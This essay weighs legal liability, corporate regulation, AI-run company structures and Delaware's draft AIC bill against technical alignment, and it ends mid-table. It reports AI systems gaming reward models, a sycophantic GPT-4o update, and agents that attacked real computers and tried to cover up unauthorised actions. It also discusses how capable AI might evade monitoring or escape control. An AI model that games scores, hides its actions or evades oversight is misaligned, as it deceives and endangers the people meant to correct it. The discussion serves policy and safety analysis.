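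The phishing example is also most convincing when a model writes only a single email. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction, might pick the targets, write the emails and build the fake web page. Its inputs would then include evidence of the crime. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a model needs a great deal of private information to judge a user's intentions, and that providing it creates new opportunities for thieves. But people already give agents access to their files and email for ordinary work, so those agents already have some of that information.

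Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI systems that go wrong without any criminal involved. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored the traffic laws, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. They accept that a system might behave well in tests and badly later, but they regard this as an engineering problem, and they call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, critics at the AI Futures Project deny that people can control advanced AI safely without aligning it.

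Many of the defences Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as a bank filtering its email, don't require legislation. The argument for law is that these defences cost money, and the people who pay are often not the ones who profit from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the newsletter essay that developers ought to bear some of the cost of misuse, but that no legal tool yet exists to make them do so.

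### Rules for companies that use AI

In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Leo Strine (2025), Delaware's former chief justice, treats AI as the latest in a line of new products, after tobacco, asbestos, leaded petrol and opioids, that made money for companies while other people bore the harm. Shareholders often earn back their whole investment and more from companies that never pay for the damage their products did. Strine therefore calls it nonsense to assume, as many scholars of company law do, that shareholders profit only after the company has met every other legitimate claim.

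He therefore wants companies, at least at first, to be strictly liable for harm that their AI causes, so that they must pay even if the victim cannot prove carelessness. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car, for example, has no practical way to show that the car's software acted unreasonably. Later, the law might excuse a company that could show, with reliable evidence, that its system was safer than human decision-making alone, but it would never accept ignorance of how the system works as an excuse.

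Strine would also limit companies' ability to avoid liability by splitting themselves into separate legal persons. Suppose a company runs driverless vans through an offshore subsidiary with $50,000 in the bank, and a van cripples a cyclist. The subsidiary could not pay the damages a court would award. Strine would let the claim pass up the chain of ownership to an entity with human investors, human directors and enough money to pay. If the company at the top could not pay either, its individual investors would have to. Because he expects technology companies to spend heavily on weakening the rules, he would also ban corporate gifts to partisan committees and require a large majority of shareholders to approve any other political spending.

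He wants changes inside companies as well as outside rules. Directors should understand how their company makes money from AI, and boards should set up a committee for the dangers of the company's main business. His proposed defence for safe systems would also give companies a reason to pay for alignment research, since they could hardly prove that a system was safe without good methods for building and testing it.

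Taiwan has tried a narrower form of liability. Audrey Tang, then the country's digital minister, described it in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Lawrence Lessig, Ching-Yi Liu and Isabel Hou*. For example, if Facebook learns that it is carrying a faked video of a minister recommending shares and does not warn users, and someone loses a million dollars, its owner Meta owes a million dollars too. Tang said that Meta became much more responsible once the law passed, and had not yet had to pay. Tang was describing the government's own law and gave no figures, but the account is of a company changing its conduct quickly without changing its aims.

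Lessig doubted that the United States could do the same. He calls both companies and democracies "analog AI", meaning institutions that people set up with an objective and that adjust their behaviour to reach it. A company's objective is profit, and a democracy's is the public good. When the two conflict in America, he told Battelle, companies win most of the time because they help to pay for elections, although people assume that democracy will win because governments have guns and prisons. Companies can stop the government from doing almost anything, though they cannot easily make it do what they want.

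Both this and the claim that outside rules have restrained companies can be true if rules were what worked wherever anyone managed to restrain companies, and America has since lost much of its ability to make them. Lessig does have ideas for regulation, such as a tax on platforms that starts when a user has been online for about two hours and then rises ever more steeply, until the platform is better off if the user leaves. But when Battelle asked him for a single rule that would deal with AI, he said there wasn't one. He would first repair politics through citizens' assemblies, in which a random sample of people receive information that both sides accept as fair and then discuss an issue face to face. *Protected Democracy* (Lessig, 2025) recommends such protected deliberation as a safeguard against AI's effects on democracy.

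### An economist's objections

In Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong*, the economist Joshua Gans called Chiang's essay on Silicon Valley an incoherent mess. Chiang had written that Google, Facebook and Amazon avoided antitrust scrutiny because they did not raise prices, and that it was almost impossible to run an online business without Google. Gans accepted that the companies had power. But he thought they clearly met the usual tests for monopoly in some markets, that they attracted considerable scrutiny and restrained themselves because of it, and that many online businesses managed without Google.

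Gans was right about the scrutiny. American authorities later took Google and Meta to court. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had broken antitrust law to keep its search monopoly, though another judge ruled for Meta in 2025. Gans's correction helps the law-first view, because if companies hold back for fear of antitrust officials, outside rules are restraining them.

Chiang had also asked why Facebook offered no paid version without advertisements, and concluded that its real goal was to show people advertisements. Gans's simpler explanation was that Facebook probably earned more from advertisers than users would pay to avoid advertisements, which suggested that the advertisements did not annoy people much. He thought the company had "found balance".

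He may well be right about the prices, but a balance between Facebook, its users and its advertisers leaves out everyone else affected. Customers can also pay for things that harm them. Lessig compares social media to processed food, whose makers do not intend to make anyone ill, although the best-selling products are often the most harmful. He says that when Kraft executives tried to sell healthier food, the company lost market share and the executives lost their jobs. The balance also depends on the law. Meta began selling ad-free subscriptions in Europe in November 2023 to comply with European rules.

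Gans also complained that Chiang never makes clear whether AI is a problem. Commenting on Gans's post, a reader called Kien raised a more serious objection, which Chiang's irony about friendly AI does not answer. People may fail to make companies ethical and still find it easy to make AI ethical. Engineers can retrain a model in a way that nobody can retrain a company's shareholders, so society's failure with companies is weak evidence about how alignment research will turn out.

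### Also needed, more important, or a distraction

The mild version of the law-first argument, which O'Reilly holds, is that AI needs law as well as technical alignment. He wants governments to register powerful models and require regular disclosure and audits, but he also calls for research on training AI to satisfy several goals at once, and he wants AI developers to help write the standards. The facts about who directs AI and how people use it are enough to support this view, and someone who puts alignment first could agree with it.

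Strine and Lessig hold that law or politics matters more than technical alignment. This view does not require dismissing the most extreme risks. Strine responds to the fear of AI escaping human control by proposing tighter rules for the companies most likely to use it. Lessig also takes that fear seriously, and told Battelle that even a 2 per cent chance of human extinction would justify aggressive regulation. Stross, too, thinks companies are the more pressing problem, but partly because he sees little sign of human-like AI.

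Narayanan and Kapoor are better described as putting defences outside the model first than as putting law first. They rank those defences ahead of alignment, though they write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, "We are not against model alignment." They are also wary of some of the laws that others want. In a second essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026, they argue against relying on restrictions on which models companies may release, partly because rivals can match the leading models within months. They would rather see governments help hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software, and improve the screening of orders for biological materials. As a review in the online law journal Jotwell points out, their case does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

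Chiang comes closest to calling alignment research a distraction. He thinks we can learn more about technologists than about AI from fears of superintelligence, though he believes those fears are probably genuine rather than a deliberate ploy. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) makes the more careful complaint that such fears have overshadowed political and economic risks. He accepts that AI could become very powerful, and explores the risk that human-level AI would concentrate the economy in a few hands and break democratic institutions.

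Alignment research is a distraction only if it takes money or attention away from law. Companies pay for much of the research themselves, and their engineers would not move to legal work if it stopped. Legislators' attention is scarcer, and a company with a well-behaved model might persuade them that they don't need to act. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar danger in the belief that safety is a property of models, because companies would benefit from being liable only when a model fails to meet its safety guarantees.

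## The case for putting technical alignment first

Fines and lawsuits can make an AI system safer only if engineers know how to change it. Writers who put technical alignment first think the engineers' methods are still too rough for very capable AI.

### How preference training works

A language model that has only learned from a large amount of text will continue any text it receives, whether or not the result helps anyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and the calendar. Engineers first train such a model on examples of questions with good answers. They then use people's preferences to improve it, because most people can tell which of two answers they prefer even if they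 could not describe a perfect one.

The people who do this work compare answers to the same question. For one of the first systems of this kind, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and each ranking gave the engineers many pairs. The engineers use the pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. If r(a) is the score of answer a and r(b) is the score of answer b, the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers a to b is:

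P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives 73 per cent, and a three-point lead gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible.

The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change them. A high score therefore means that people would probably choose an answer over its rivals, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is true or safe. The formula also assumes that a single hidden score lies behind people's choices, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. It treats disagreements that come from different values much like random error.

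In the last stage the language model writes answers to new questions and the reward model scores them. The training program then changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from its starting behaviour:

adjusted reward = r(answer) − β × drift

The higher engineers set β, the closer the model stays to the original and the less it changes to raise its score. They usually measure drift from the original by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and large when the new model favours answers that the original almost never gave.

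Paying people to compare a model's answers is expensive, so developers have handed some of the judging to AI. In a method called constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and engineers train it on the results. This saves human labour but makes the model's behaviour depend on how good the principles are, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, replaced its list of principles with a long document that also explains the reasons for them. Claude uses the document to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on both. The company told readers to keep in mind the "gap between intention and reality".

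Training changes what a model does but doesn't reveal why. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining the activity inside a model while it works. Anthropic's team long hoped to break whole models down into parts people could understand. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now puts more effort into work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting unwanted aims that a model does not state. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The work has become more urgent because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who check a model by reading its reasoning may miss more.

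### A score in place of the goal

Engineers want AI systems to give helpful answers, but they cannot measure helpfulness directly, so they train the system to raise a score that usually rises with helpfulness. Lambert describes models that learned to write long, confident answers because these scored well, though they were no more useful. Others repeated rare words because of a quirk in the reward model, which assigns the score. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it agree so readily that when a user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", it called this "incredibly powerful".

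These models got better at earning a high score, but the score was the wrong target. This differs from a model memorising its training examples and then doing badly on new ones. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, which is popularly stated as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect with a method that has since become common. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges, so they could look up the "true" score of any answer. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized a language model to score well on the smaller ones. The true score rose at first but fell once the language model had drifted far enough from its starting point, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

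Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of human feedback. In their formula, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly with the square root of either the drift engineers allow or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Because logarithms grow so slowly, the formula implies that doubling the gain 1,000 comparisons can support would take about a trillion comparisons. Allowing more drift without collecting more comparisons gains nothing and risks making the model worse.

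Companies have the same trouble with their own targets. Wells Fargo, an American bank, wanted customers to use more of its services, so it set sales quotas for branch staff. By 2016 regulators had found that staff might have opened around two million accounts and credit cards without customers' permission. The executives who told researchers they would cut maintenance to meet an earnings target were describing similar behavior at the top of a company. On Bakan's account, profit itself is a stand-in for whatever good a company is supposed to do for society.

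Wells Fargo could eventually be caught because its customers knew whether they had asked for a credit card. But if an AI system becomes much better at designing drugs or writing security software than the people who compare its answers, those people may be unable to tell a sound design from one that only looks sound, and training will then reward both.

### What a likeness to companies can prove

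Supporters of putting technical alignment first start from this flaw and predict that if AI systems come to plan and invent much better than people do, people will struggle to judge their work, notice their mistakes and stop them. Nobody could reliably correct such a system from outside, so everyone would have to rely on the aims that training had given it. Supporters therefore want engineers to learn how to give a system the right aims before anyone builds one that capable.

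One possible reply is that societies have lived with powerful artificial agents, in the form of companies, for centuries. Scott Alexander, a critic of Chiang, accepted a surprising amount of this comparison between companies and AI in his 2018 essay for Slate Star Codex. He described evolution, capitalism and politics as processes that each push relentlessly towards one thing, and he expected future AI to do the same. He wrote that the people at Facebook know offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

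Alexander objected to the further step of concluding from the likeness between companies and AI that fears about AI are absurd. He pointed out that a fusion power plant would work in much the same way as a star, and nobody takes this as proof that there will never be fusion power. The argument can be taken further than he took it. If companies do harm because they pursue one goal and ignore everything else, that is some reason to worry about machines that do the same.

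His argument works against anyone who uses the comparison to dismiss the danger. It does not touch Strine or Lessig, who take the danger seriously and want to meet it with law. Some of Alexander's own readers thought that he had missed Chiang's point, which was about capitalism, and others noticed that he gave no reasons of his own to expect AI to be dangerous. (He replied that he would answer a direct argument if Chiang made one, and linked to an introduction he had written.)

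Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, asked how well companies work as a model for AI that outthinks people. He agreed that a company is an agent and can do things no individual could. SpaceX designs better rockets than any one engineer could, because it can divide the work among specialists. But some work can't be divided this way. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

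To see how much a group gains by pooling ideas, Miles imagined each member suggesting one idea and the group picking the best. If a single person's ideas have an average quality of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the best of 100 ideas will average about 150, and the best of 1,000 only about 165. Miles's own simulation gave lower figures but the same pattern. Aouad and colleagues found the same slow growth in preference training, which they also compare to picking the best of many random draws.

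Real companies do worse than this, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and somebody in charge has to recognise the best one. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a commentator thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but the move helped it win. Miles argued that a company playing Go by committee would have rejected the move even if an employee had suggested it. Similarly, according to the educational site AISafety.info, ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have discovered general relativity.

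The history of companies shows how societies have managed agents that have a wider range of abilities than one person but are hardly any cleverer. This leaves a gap in the law-first argument, but it matters only to the extent that AI exceeds human ability in the skills that make an agent hard to control, such as strategy and deception. In some technical fields, AI systems already find solutions that experts had missed. That doesn't mean they could outwit a government, which has its own experts and, increasingly, its own AI.

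### Where companies and very capable AI differ

Companies are made up of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or go to prison. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the extreme example of a company that has its rival's chief executive murdered. The company would get most of the benefit, but the managers who arranged the killing would take most of the risk. Many people inside a company therefore have their own reasons to restrain it. Even a tobacco company's staff would presumably balk at a plan that killed everyone, themselves included.

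This may not provide much restraint. *What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?* draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who showed that groups don't always act in their members' interests, and adds that most chief executives have little room to act. Tobacco companies found plenty of people willing to sell cigarettes. Staff seem to be a weak safeguard against harm to strangers, though a much stronger one when the harm would reach them too.

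A supporter of the law-first view can reply that people are still involved. Companies own the leading AI systems, and a court can fine or imprison an executive who approved a reckless release. This is largely true in 2026, but AI agents already take some harmful steps that no employee chose. Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have attacked the computers of real people and organisations, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. An employee needed for such an attack could refuse to take part, but when an agent carries one out, managers may learn of it only afterwards.

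Companies are also slow, as Stross's phrase "slow AIs" implies. A large company can do far more work than one person, but it can't react faster than the people in it. Miles thinks this is a big part of why companies can be controlled, since even governments can sometimes move quickly enough to deal with them. As of 2026, software can already act many times before an official has read the first report.

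Regulators have some experience with fast software. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped to drive the Dow Jones share index down by almost 1,000 points, and the index recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. No judge could have intervened in time. American regulators responded with rules that automatically halt trading in a share whose price moves too far too fast. Rules can work at the speed of software if somebody builds them in beforehand. The halts succeed partly because all the orders pass through an exchange and the trading programs do not try to get round it. An AI agent with access to the open internet does not have to pass through any single exchange, and a system that looks for ways around restrictions would look for a way around an automatic stop too.

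A company also cannot copy itself easily. It can register a subsidiary in an afternoon, but the subsidiary does nothing until somebody hires and trains staff. An AI developer can start another copy of a model as soon as it has the computing power, and a company run by AI agents could copy its entire workforce. According to Arbital, copies of a very capable system will cooperate perfectly, without the quarrels and misunderstandings that slow down large companies. In 2026, developers already run many copies at once, though copies of one model can still work at cross purposes.

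Copying also helps regulators. One test of a model covers all its identical copies, whereas an inspector who has interviewed one bank clerk knows little about the next. The developer can correct every copy it controls. The most capable models also need expensive chips and a lot of electricity, which governments can monitor. These advantages disappear when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall all the copies.

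For the technical-first view, the most important difference between corporate harm and AI harm is whether anyone could still enforce the law afterwards. Courts have so far survived the worst harms companies have caused. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the plant's American parent, Union Carbide, settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989. Many survivors thought the sum shamefully low, but there were survivors, a government to represent them and a company to pay. Arbital notes that companies operate among rivals, governments and a public at least as clever as they are. An AI system that overpowered all of these would leave nobody able to enforce a judgment.

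Damages lose their deterrent effect long before that point, because even a very rich company can be "judgment-proof", meaning it cannot pay what a court would award. A company worth $10 billion can lose no more from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $10 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little extra reason to prevent the larger one.

Defenders of law can answer that much of it applies before any harm is done. A nuclear plant needs a licence before it starts up, and in most countries a drug company must test a new medicine before selling it. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they can also argue that an AI catastrophe beyond the reach of courts remains speculative. It is true that, as of 2026, courts have survived all the harm AI has done, but that is a poor reason to rely on lawsuits in the future, because after a catastrophe that courts did not survive, none would be left to hear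 the case.

### A duty that nobody knows how to meet

A legislature could require every AI system to be safe, but nobody has a good remedy for a system that pursues the wrong aims. Regulators could require seat belts because engineers had already invented good ones. Lambert thinks preference training will always chase the score to some degree, because the score comes from a model of people's preferences rather than the preferences themselves. Anthropic admits that even if its present methods work now, they might fail as models become more capable. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that if the technical problems go well beyond what the company's approaches can solve, things look "rather grim for everyone".

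Law depends less on technical ability than the argument suggests, because a company can always obey a law against releasing unsafe systems by not releasing them, which requires no knowledge of alignment. A ban would also protect people for as long as governments could enforce it, though it would not by itself produce the knowledge needed to build the system safely.

The law can also give companies a reason to develop the missing knowledge. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90 per cent within roughly five years, although the industry protested that it had no way to do so. Officials had to postpone some deadlines, but by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. Liability can have the same effect. If a developer expects to pay $500 million for the harm its agents will do next year, research that would halve that harm is worth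 up to $250 million to it.

Congress had an advantage, however, because an inspector could measure what came out of an exhaust pipe. Nobody can yet measure an AI system's aims with comparable confidence. A legislature could require a minimum score on a safety test, but companies would train their systems to pass the test, and the score would become one more stand-in for what people wanted. Better ways of inspecting a system's internal activity would make such a law much harder to cheat. Some technical work therefore has to come before the strictest laws can be effective, even if the law funds that work.

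Liability also gives companies more reason to fund some kinds of research than others. A company that expects lawsuits over bad medical advice or flattery of delusional users will spend money to prevent both. It has much less reason to study how a far more capable system might deceive the people testing it, because any resulting harm may be years away, may never happen, and could be greater than any court could make the company pay for. Governments that want this research will probably have to fund it themselves or order companies to do it.

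## The case for making law bind AI systems directly

Some lawyers and computer scientists reject the choice between law and technical alignment, and want the law to act on AI systems directly. One proposal is to train AI systems to obey the law, so that they refuse illegal orders as a decent employee would. This is still technical alignment, but legislatures would set many of its aims. Another proposal is to let AI agents run a special kind of company that victims could sue, in the hope that the agents would behave well to protect the company's money. This requires agents to plan ahead, but not to respect the law.

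### Why instructions have gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, compares AI systems with employees. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every situation that might arise. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and because some things, such as how much care a worker takes, are hard to prove in court. The paper argues that the reward an AI system receives in training is incomplete for much the same reasons.

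Their example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Someone puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but laws and customs supply the missing terms. The worker walks round the vase, knowing that breaking it would anger the boss and draw disapproval from colleagues, and that a court would probably read a duty of care into the contract.

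Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that engineers should build systems that can work out what a community's rules require, instead of trying to write a complete reward function. That was a distant goal in 2018. Today's language models are trained on many statutes and judgments, so getting them to follow the law is now a harder problem than getting them to work out what it requires.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

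Cullen O'Keefe, who had argued that safety is sometimes a property of the model, took up this problem with three other legal scholars in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever gives the orders and will break the law for them. A crime boss, or a president who wants to lock up opponents, has always needed help from other people, some of whom refuse or go to the press. An agent trained only to follow instructions will do neither. O'Keefe and his colleagues want developers to build agents that refuse to break a broad set of laws, especially criminal law and the constitutional limits on government, whoever gives the order.

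Such refusals would restore a restraint that a company loses when software replaces its employees. They would also stop an owner from using an obedient system to cheat strangers, which alignment in the narrow sense does not prevent.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties on AI agents themselves. An agent could have legal duties without having rights or owning anything, and nobody would need to decide whether it was conscious.

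O'Keefe and Gillian Hadfield also contributed to a seventeen-author survey of the wider field, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026). It defines legal alignment as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Citing 2026 work by Jack Boeglin of the University of Pennsylvania, it says law and alignment fit together partly because they share a problem that law has long dealt with: agents who act on someone else's authority and have incentives of their own.

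Unlike regulation of AI companies, legal alignment applies legal rules to the AI system's own behavior. Suppose a debt-collection firm tells its AI agent to threaten debtors with arrest, which American law forbids. A regulator can fine the firm after debtors complain and officials investigate. A legally aligned agent would not send the threat, acting as if the statute bound it even though it binds only the firm. Kolt and colleagues want both and say that legal alignment cannot replace regulation. Regulators could, for instance, give researchers the access they need to test whether agents obey the law.

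The main attraction of taking an AI system's aims from law is that a statute has at least been through a legislature, whereas AI companies write the principles that guide their own models, often with little public scrutiny. California and New York have taken a small step in this direction. Each has passed a law on the most advanced models that lists, among the risks, a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

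Making law bind AI systems directly does not avoid the technical problem of alignment. Engineers would have to train systems to obey the law with much the same methods that taught models to flatter their users, and a system might learn only to look lawful to whoever grades it.

### What the law leaves out and gets wrong

Much harm is legal. Oil companies sold leaded petrol lawfully for decades, and a law-following agent in their marketing department in 1960 would have helped them sell more. If companies persuade legislators not to ban a harmful practice, a law-following agent won't oppose it either. Kolt and colleagues accept the general point and describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" on good behaviour.

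Laws written for human minds leave another gap. Fraud usually requires an intention to deceive, and there is no agreed way to show that a language model had one. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by basing the legal test on the agent's conduct instead, as a draft bill in Delaware would.

Laws can also be unjust. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required American citizens to help catch people who had escaped from slavery, and many of those who broke it are now considered heroes. Kolt and colleagues base their case on law made by legitimate democratic institutions, but an elected Congress passed that act, although the people it harmed most could not vote. An AI company that sells its agents worldwide must also decide what to do in countries where criticizing the government is a crime.

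Developers could reduce this danger by training an agent to refuse illegal tasks without training it to enforce the law. Such an agent would not help a user commit a burglary, but it would not report a fugitive either. They could also limit the agent's duties to rules that nearly all legal systems share, such as those against violence, theft and fraud. That seems the most defensible version of the proposal, but it weakens the argument from democratic legitimacy, because someone other than the legislature, most likely the AI company, would choose which laws bind the agent.

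Even a good law needs interpretation. Suppose a user in Texas asks an agent running on a server in Ireland to collect photographs of people in Germany. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might apply, including where the system operates, where the developer or user is, and where the affected people live. Someone must also decide whether to read a statute by its words or by its purpose. An agent that refused whenever two lawyers might disagree would be nearly useless, but if it went ahead whenever it could find a legal argument for doing so, it would behave like an aggressive corporate lawyer.

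The survey suggests borrowing lawyers' methods for such problems, including reasoning from earlier cases and applying the canons of interpretation, which are rules of thumb for reading statutes. These methods narrow the range of answers, but judges who use the same canons still disagree. When a judge misreads a statute, the losing side can appeal, but a model's misreading could affect millions of tasks before it reached a court. The developer could then simultaneously correct all the copies it controls.

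### The A-corp

Training may fail, so other scholars want AI agents to have something the law can take away. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, start with the practical difficulty of identifying the responsible agent. They imagine a household that asks its AI assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send out a group of small, cheap ones. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody can tell which agent made the decision.

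Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need to establish. "Thin" identity links an AI system's action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity sorts the agents themselves into lasting units, each with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that caused the harm. The paper illustrates the need for thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, no punishment will deter Betty.

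Supporters of binding AI systems directly argue that holding humans responsible is not enough, because an agent's owner often cannot predict or watch what it does. If a Wal-Mart employee murders people, the law may hold Wal-Mart liable, but it also punishes the employee, who could have prevented the murders most easily.

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to put their names on record, which many American states do not require of owners of ordinary limited liability companies. The owners would normally have limited liability, though Arbel and colleagues would accept stricter rules if experience showed they were needed.

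The owner would give an AI manager a digital key that serves as the company's signature. The law would treat everything signed with the key, and only that, as the company's act. The manager could issue weaker keys, called tokens, to other agents. One token might let an agent inspect the network settings but not change them, and another might let an agent spend up to $100. A bank would check the signature against a public register, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine, and would not need to know which model had signed. Investigators could trace a token back to the manager and then to the human owner, so the company could not escape liability by blaming a rogue subordinate.

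The argument that damages would influence the AI manager goes as follows:

1. An AI agent with a goal needs money and computing power to pursue it.
2. The A-corp holds the money and pays for the computing power.
3. If the A-corp injures someone, a court takes some of that money.
4. A competent manager will therefore avoid harms that cost more than they gain, even if it cares nothing for the law.
5. For the same reason, it will give powerful keys only to agents that share its goals, so the whole company comes to act like a single agent.

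Managers will make mistakes about whom to trust. Arbel and colleagues expect companies whose managers make these mistakes to waste money and fail, leaving the better-organised ones in business.

The A-corp is a good way to find a responsible human. The argument that it would deter the agents is weaker, because it works only if the agents managing the company want something beyond their present task. An agent that only wants to finish today's delivery has little to lose if a court takes the company's assets next year. The owner can also withdraw the profits. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that an owner might pay agents a salary by letting them spend some of the company's assets on their own goals. People would then be funding goals that nobody chose so that courts had something to confiscate. As engineers get better at building agents with no goals except their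 owners', fines become less able to deter the agents independently of the owners, and limited liability partly protects the owners.

When badly run companies fail, that does little for the people they injured before failing. Such failures may also favour companies that hide harm well over companies that avoid it.

Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough, because some people cannot check an AI system's registration beforehand, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-run vehicle, and others, such as a buyer of illegal goods, would rather not know. They think the law should eventually require agents that act in public to work through a registered A-corp, and require businesses to check those agents' credentials as banks check their customers' identities.

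### Delaware's draft bill

Delaware is considering something similar. A state committee on business uses of AI proposed the legislation in June 2026, according to Spotlight Delaware. Earlier, when legislators asked for a draft, state senator Stephanie Hansen said in Delaware News that the programme would put Delaware "ahead of other states". Delaware had a similar attitude when it competed for companies in the 1890s.

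The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Each AIC would have a single owner and an AI agent as its manager. It could sue, be sued and do whatever was "necessary or convenient" for its stated purpose, which could be any lawful business except banking. The manager would have to keep a signed record of everything it did.

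At first, AICs would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can exempt participants from some state rules. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply. Each trial could last up to 24 months. The AIC could test its product only with businesses or other organisations it had told about the arrangement. Applicants would have to swear that they could shut the agent down. Officials could suspend a trial and order the company dissolved, and the act would expire after three years unless legislators renewed it.

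The draft proposes that courts presume that an agent knew whatever it could work out from its training, and that it intended any consequence a sensible person would have foreseen. A victim would not have to prove what went on inside the model.

The rules on capital and the owner's liability are less clear. The owner must give the AIC enough capital for its business, and at least a minimum that Delaware's Secretary of State would set. If the AIC has that capital when it causes harm, the owner is not liable merely because the AIC was acting for it. The owner is still liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful breach of the law, or allowed business that it should have known was outside the stated purpose. But another clause requires the owner to maintain the AIC's capital and lets creditors enforce that duty. A large court judgment would push many AICs below the required level. Read literally,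 this clause would then make the owner pay for the judgment, which the limit on liability seems to rule out. Legislators ought to resolve this conflict before a victim has to litigate it.

Only companies and other organisations may apply to the sandbox, so an AIC's owner would itself be a legal entity. A victim looking for a human behind the AIC would first find another company. Arbel and colleagues want AICs to have identifiable human owners so that victims can avoid this kind of search.

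John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, set out the supporters' case in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Fortune, 2026). They argue that a legal identity makes an agent traceable and gives courts "a defined target" for damages. This is a real benefit when nobody can otherwise tell who sent an agent, but a smaller one when a known firm runs the agent, because the victim can sue the firm.

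Patibanda-Sanchez's office would also chair the committee that approves the trials and run the sandbox day to day. Applicants could not challenge the committee's decisions in court, and the public could not demand to see the records applicants submitted. A state that wants to attract a new industry would therefore be supervising it largely out of public view. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the draft in the legislature. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

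Argentina also has a proposal for AI-run companies. Once several places allow such companies, an owner could register wherever the capital requirement is lowest. The law professor Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) similarly predicted that companies run by algorithms would be useful mainly for crime and would move to the least regulated places. Arbel and colleagues reply that a large country could refuse unregistered agents access to its markets and computing power.

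### Splitting a business to avoid paying

The most precise objection to AI-run companies is that an AI entity costs almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many entities, each with very little capital. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes this objection in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026).

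Suppose that an owner runs 100 AI-driven vans. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them will cause a disaster costing $10 million, and better sensors costing $60,000 a year would prevent it. The effect of splitting the business is easy to calculate:

| How the owner organises the vans | Most the owner can lose in one disaster | Expected loss per year | Does it pay to buy the sensors? |
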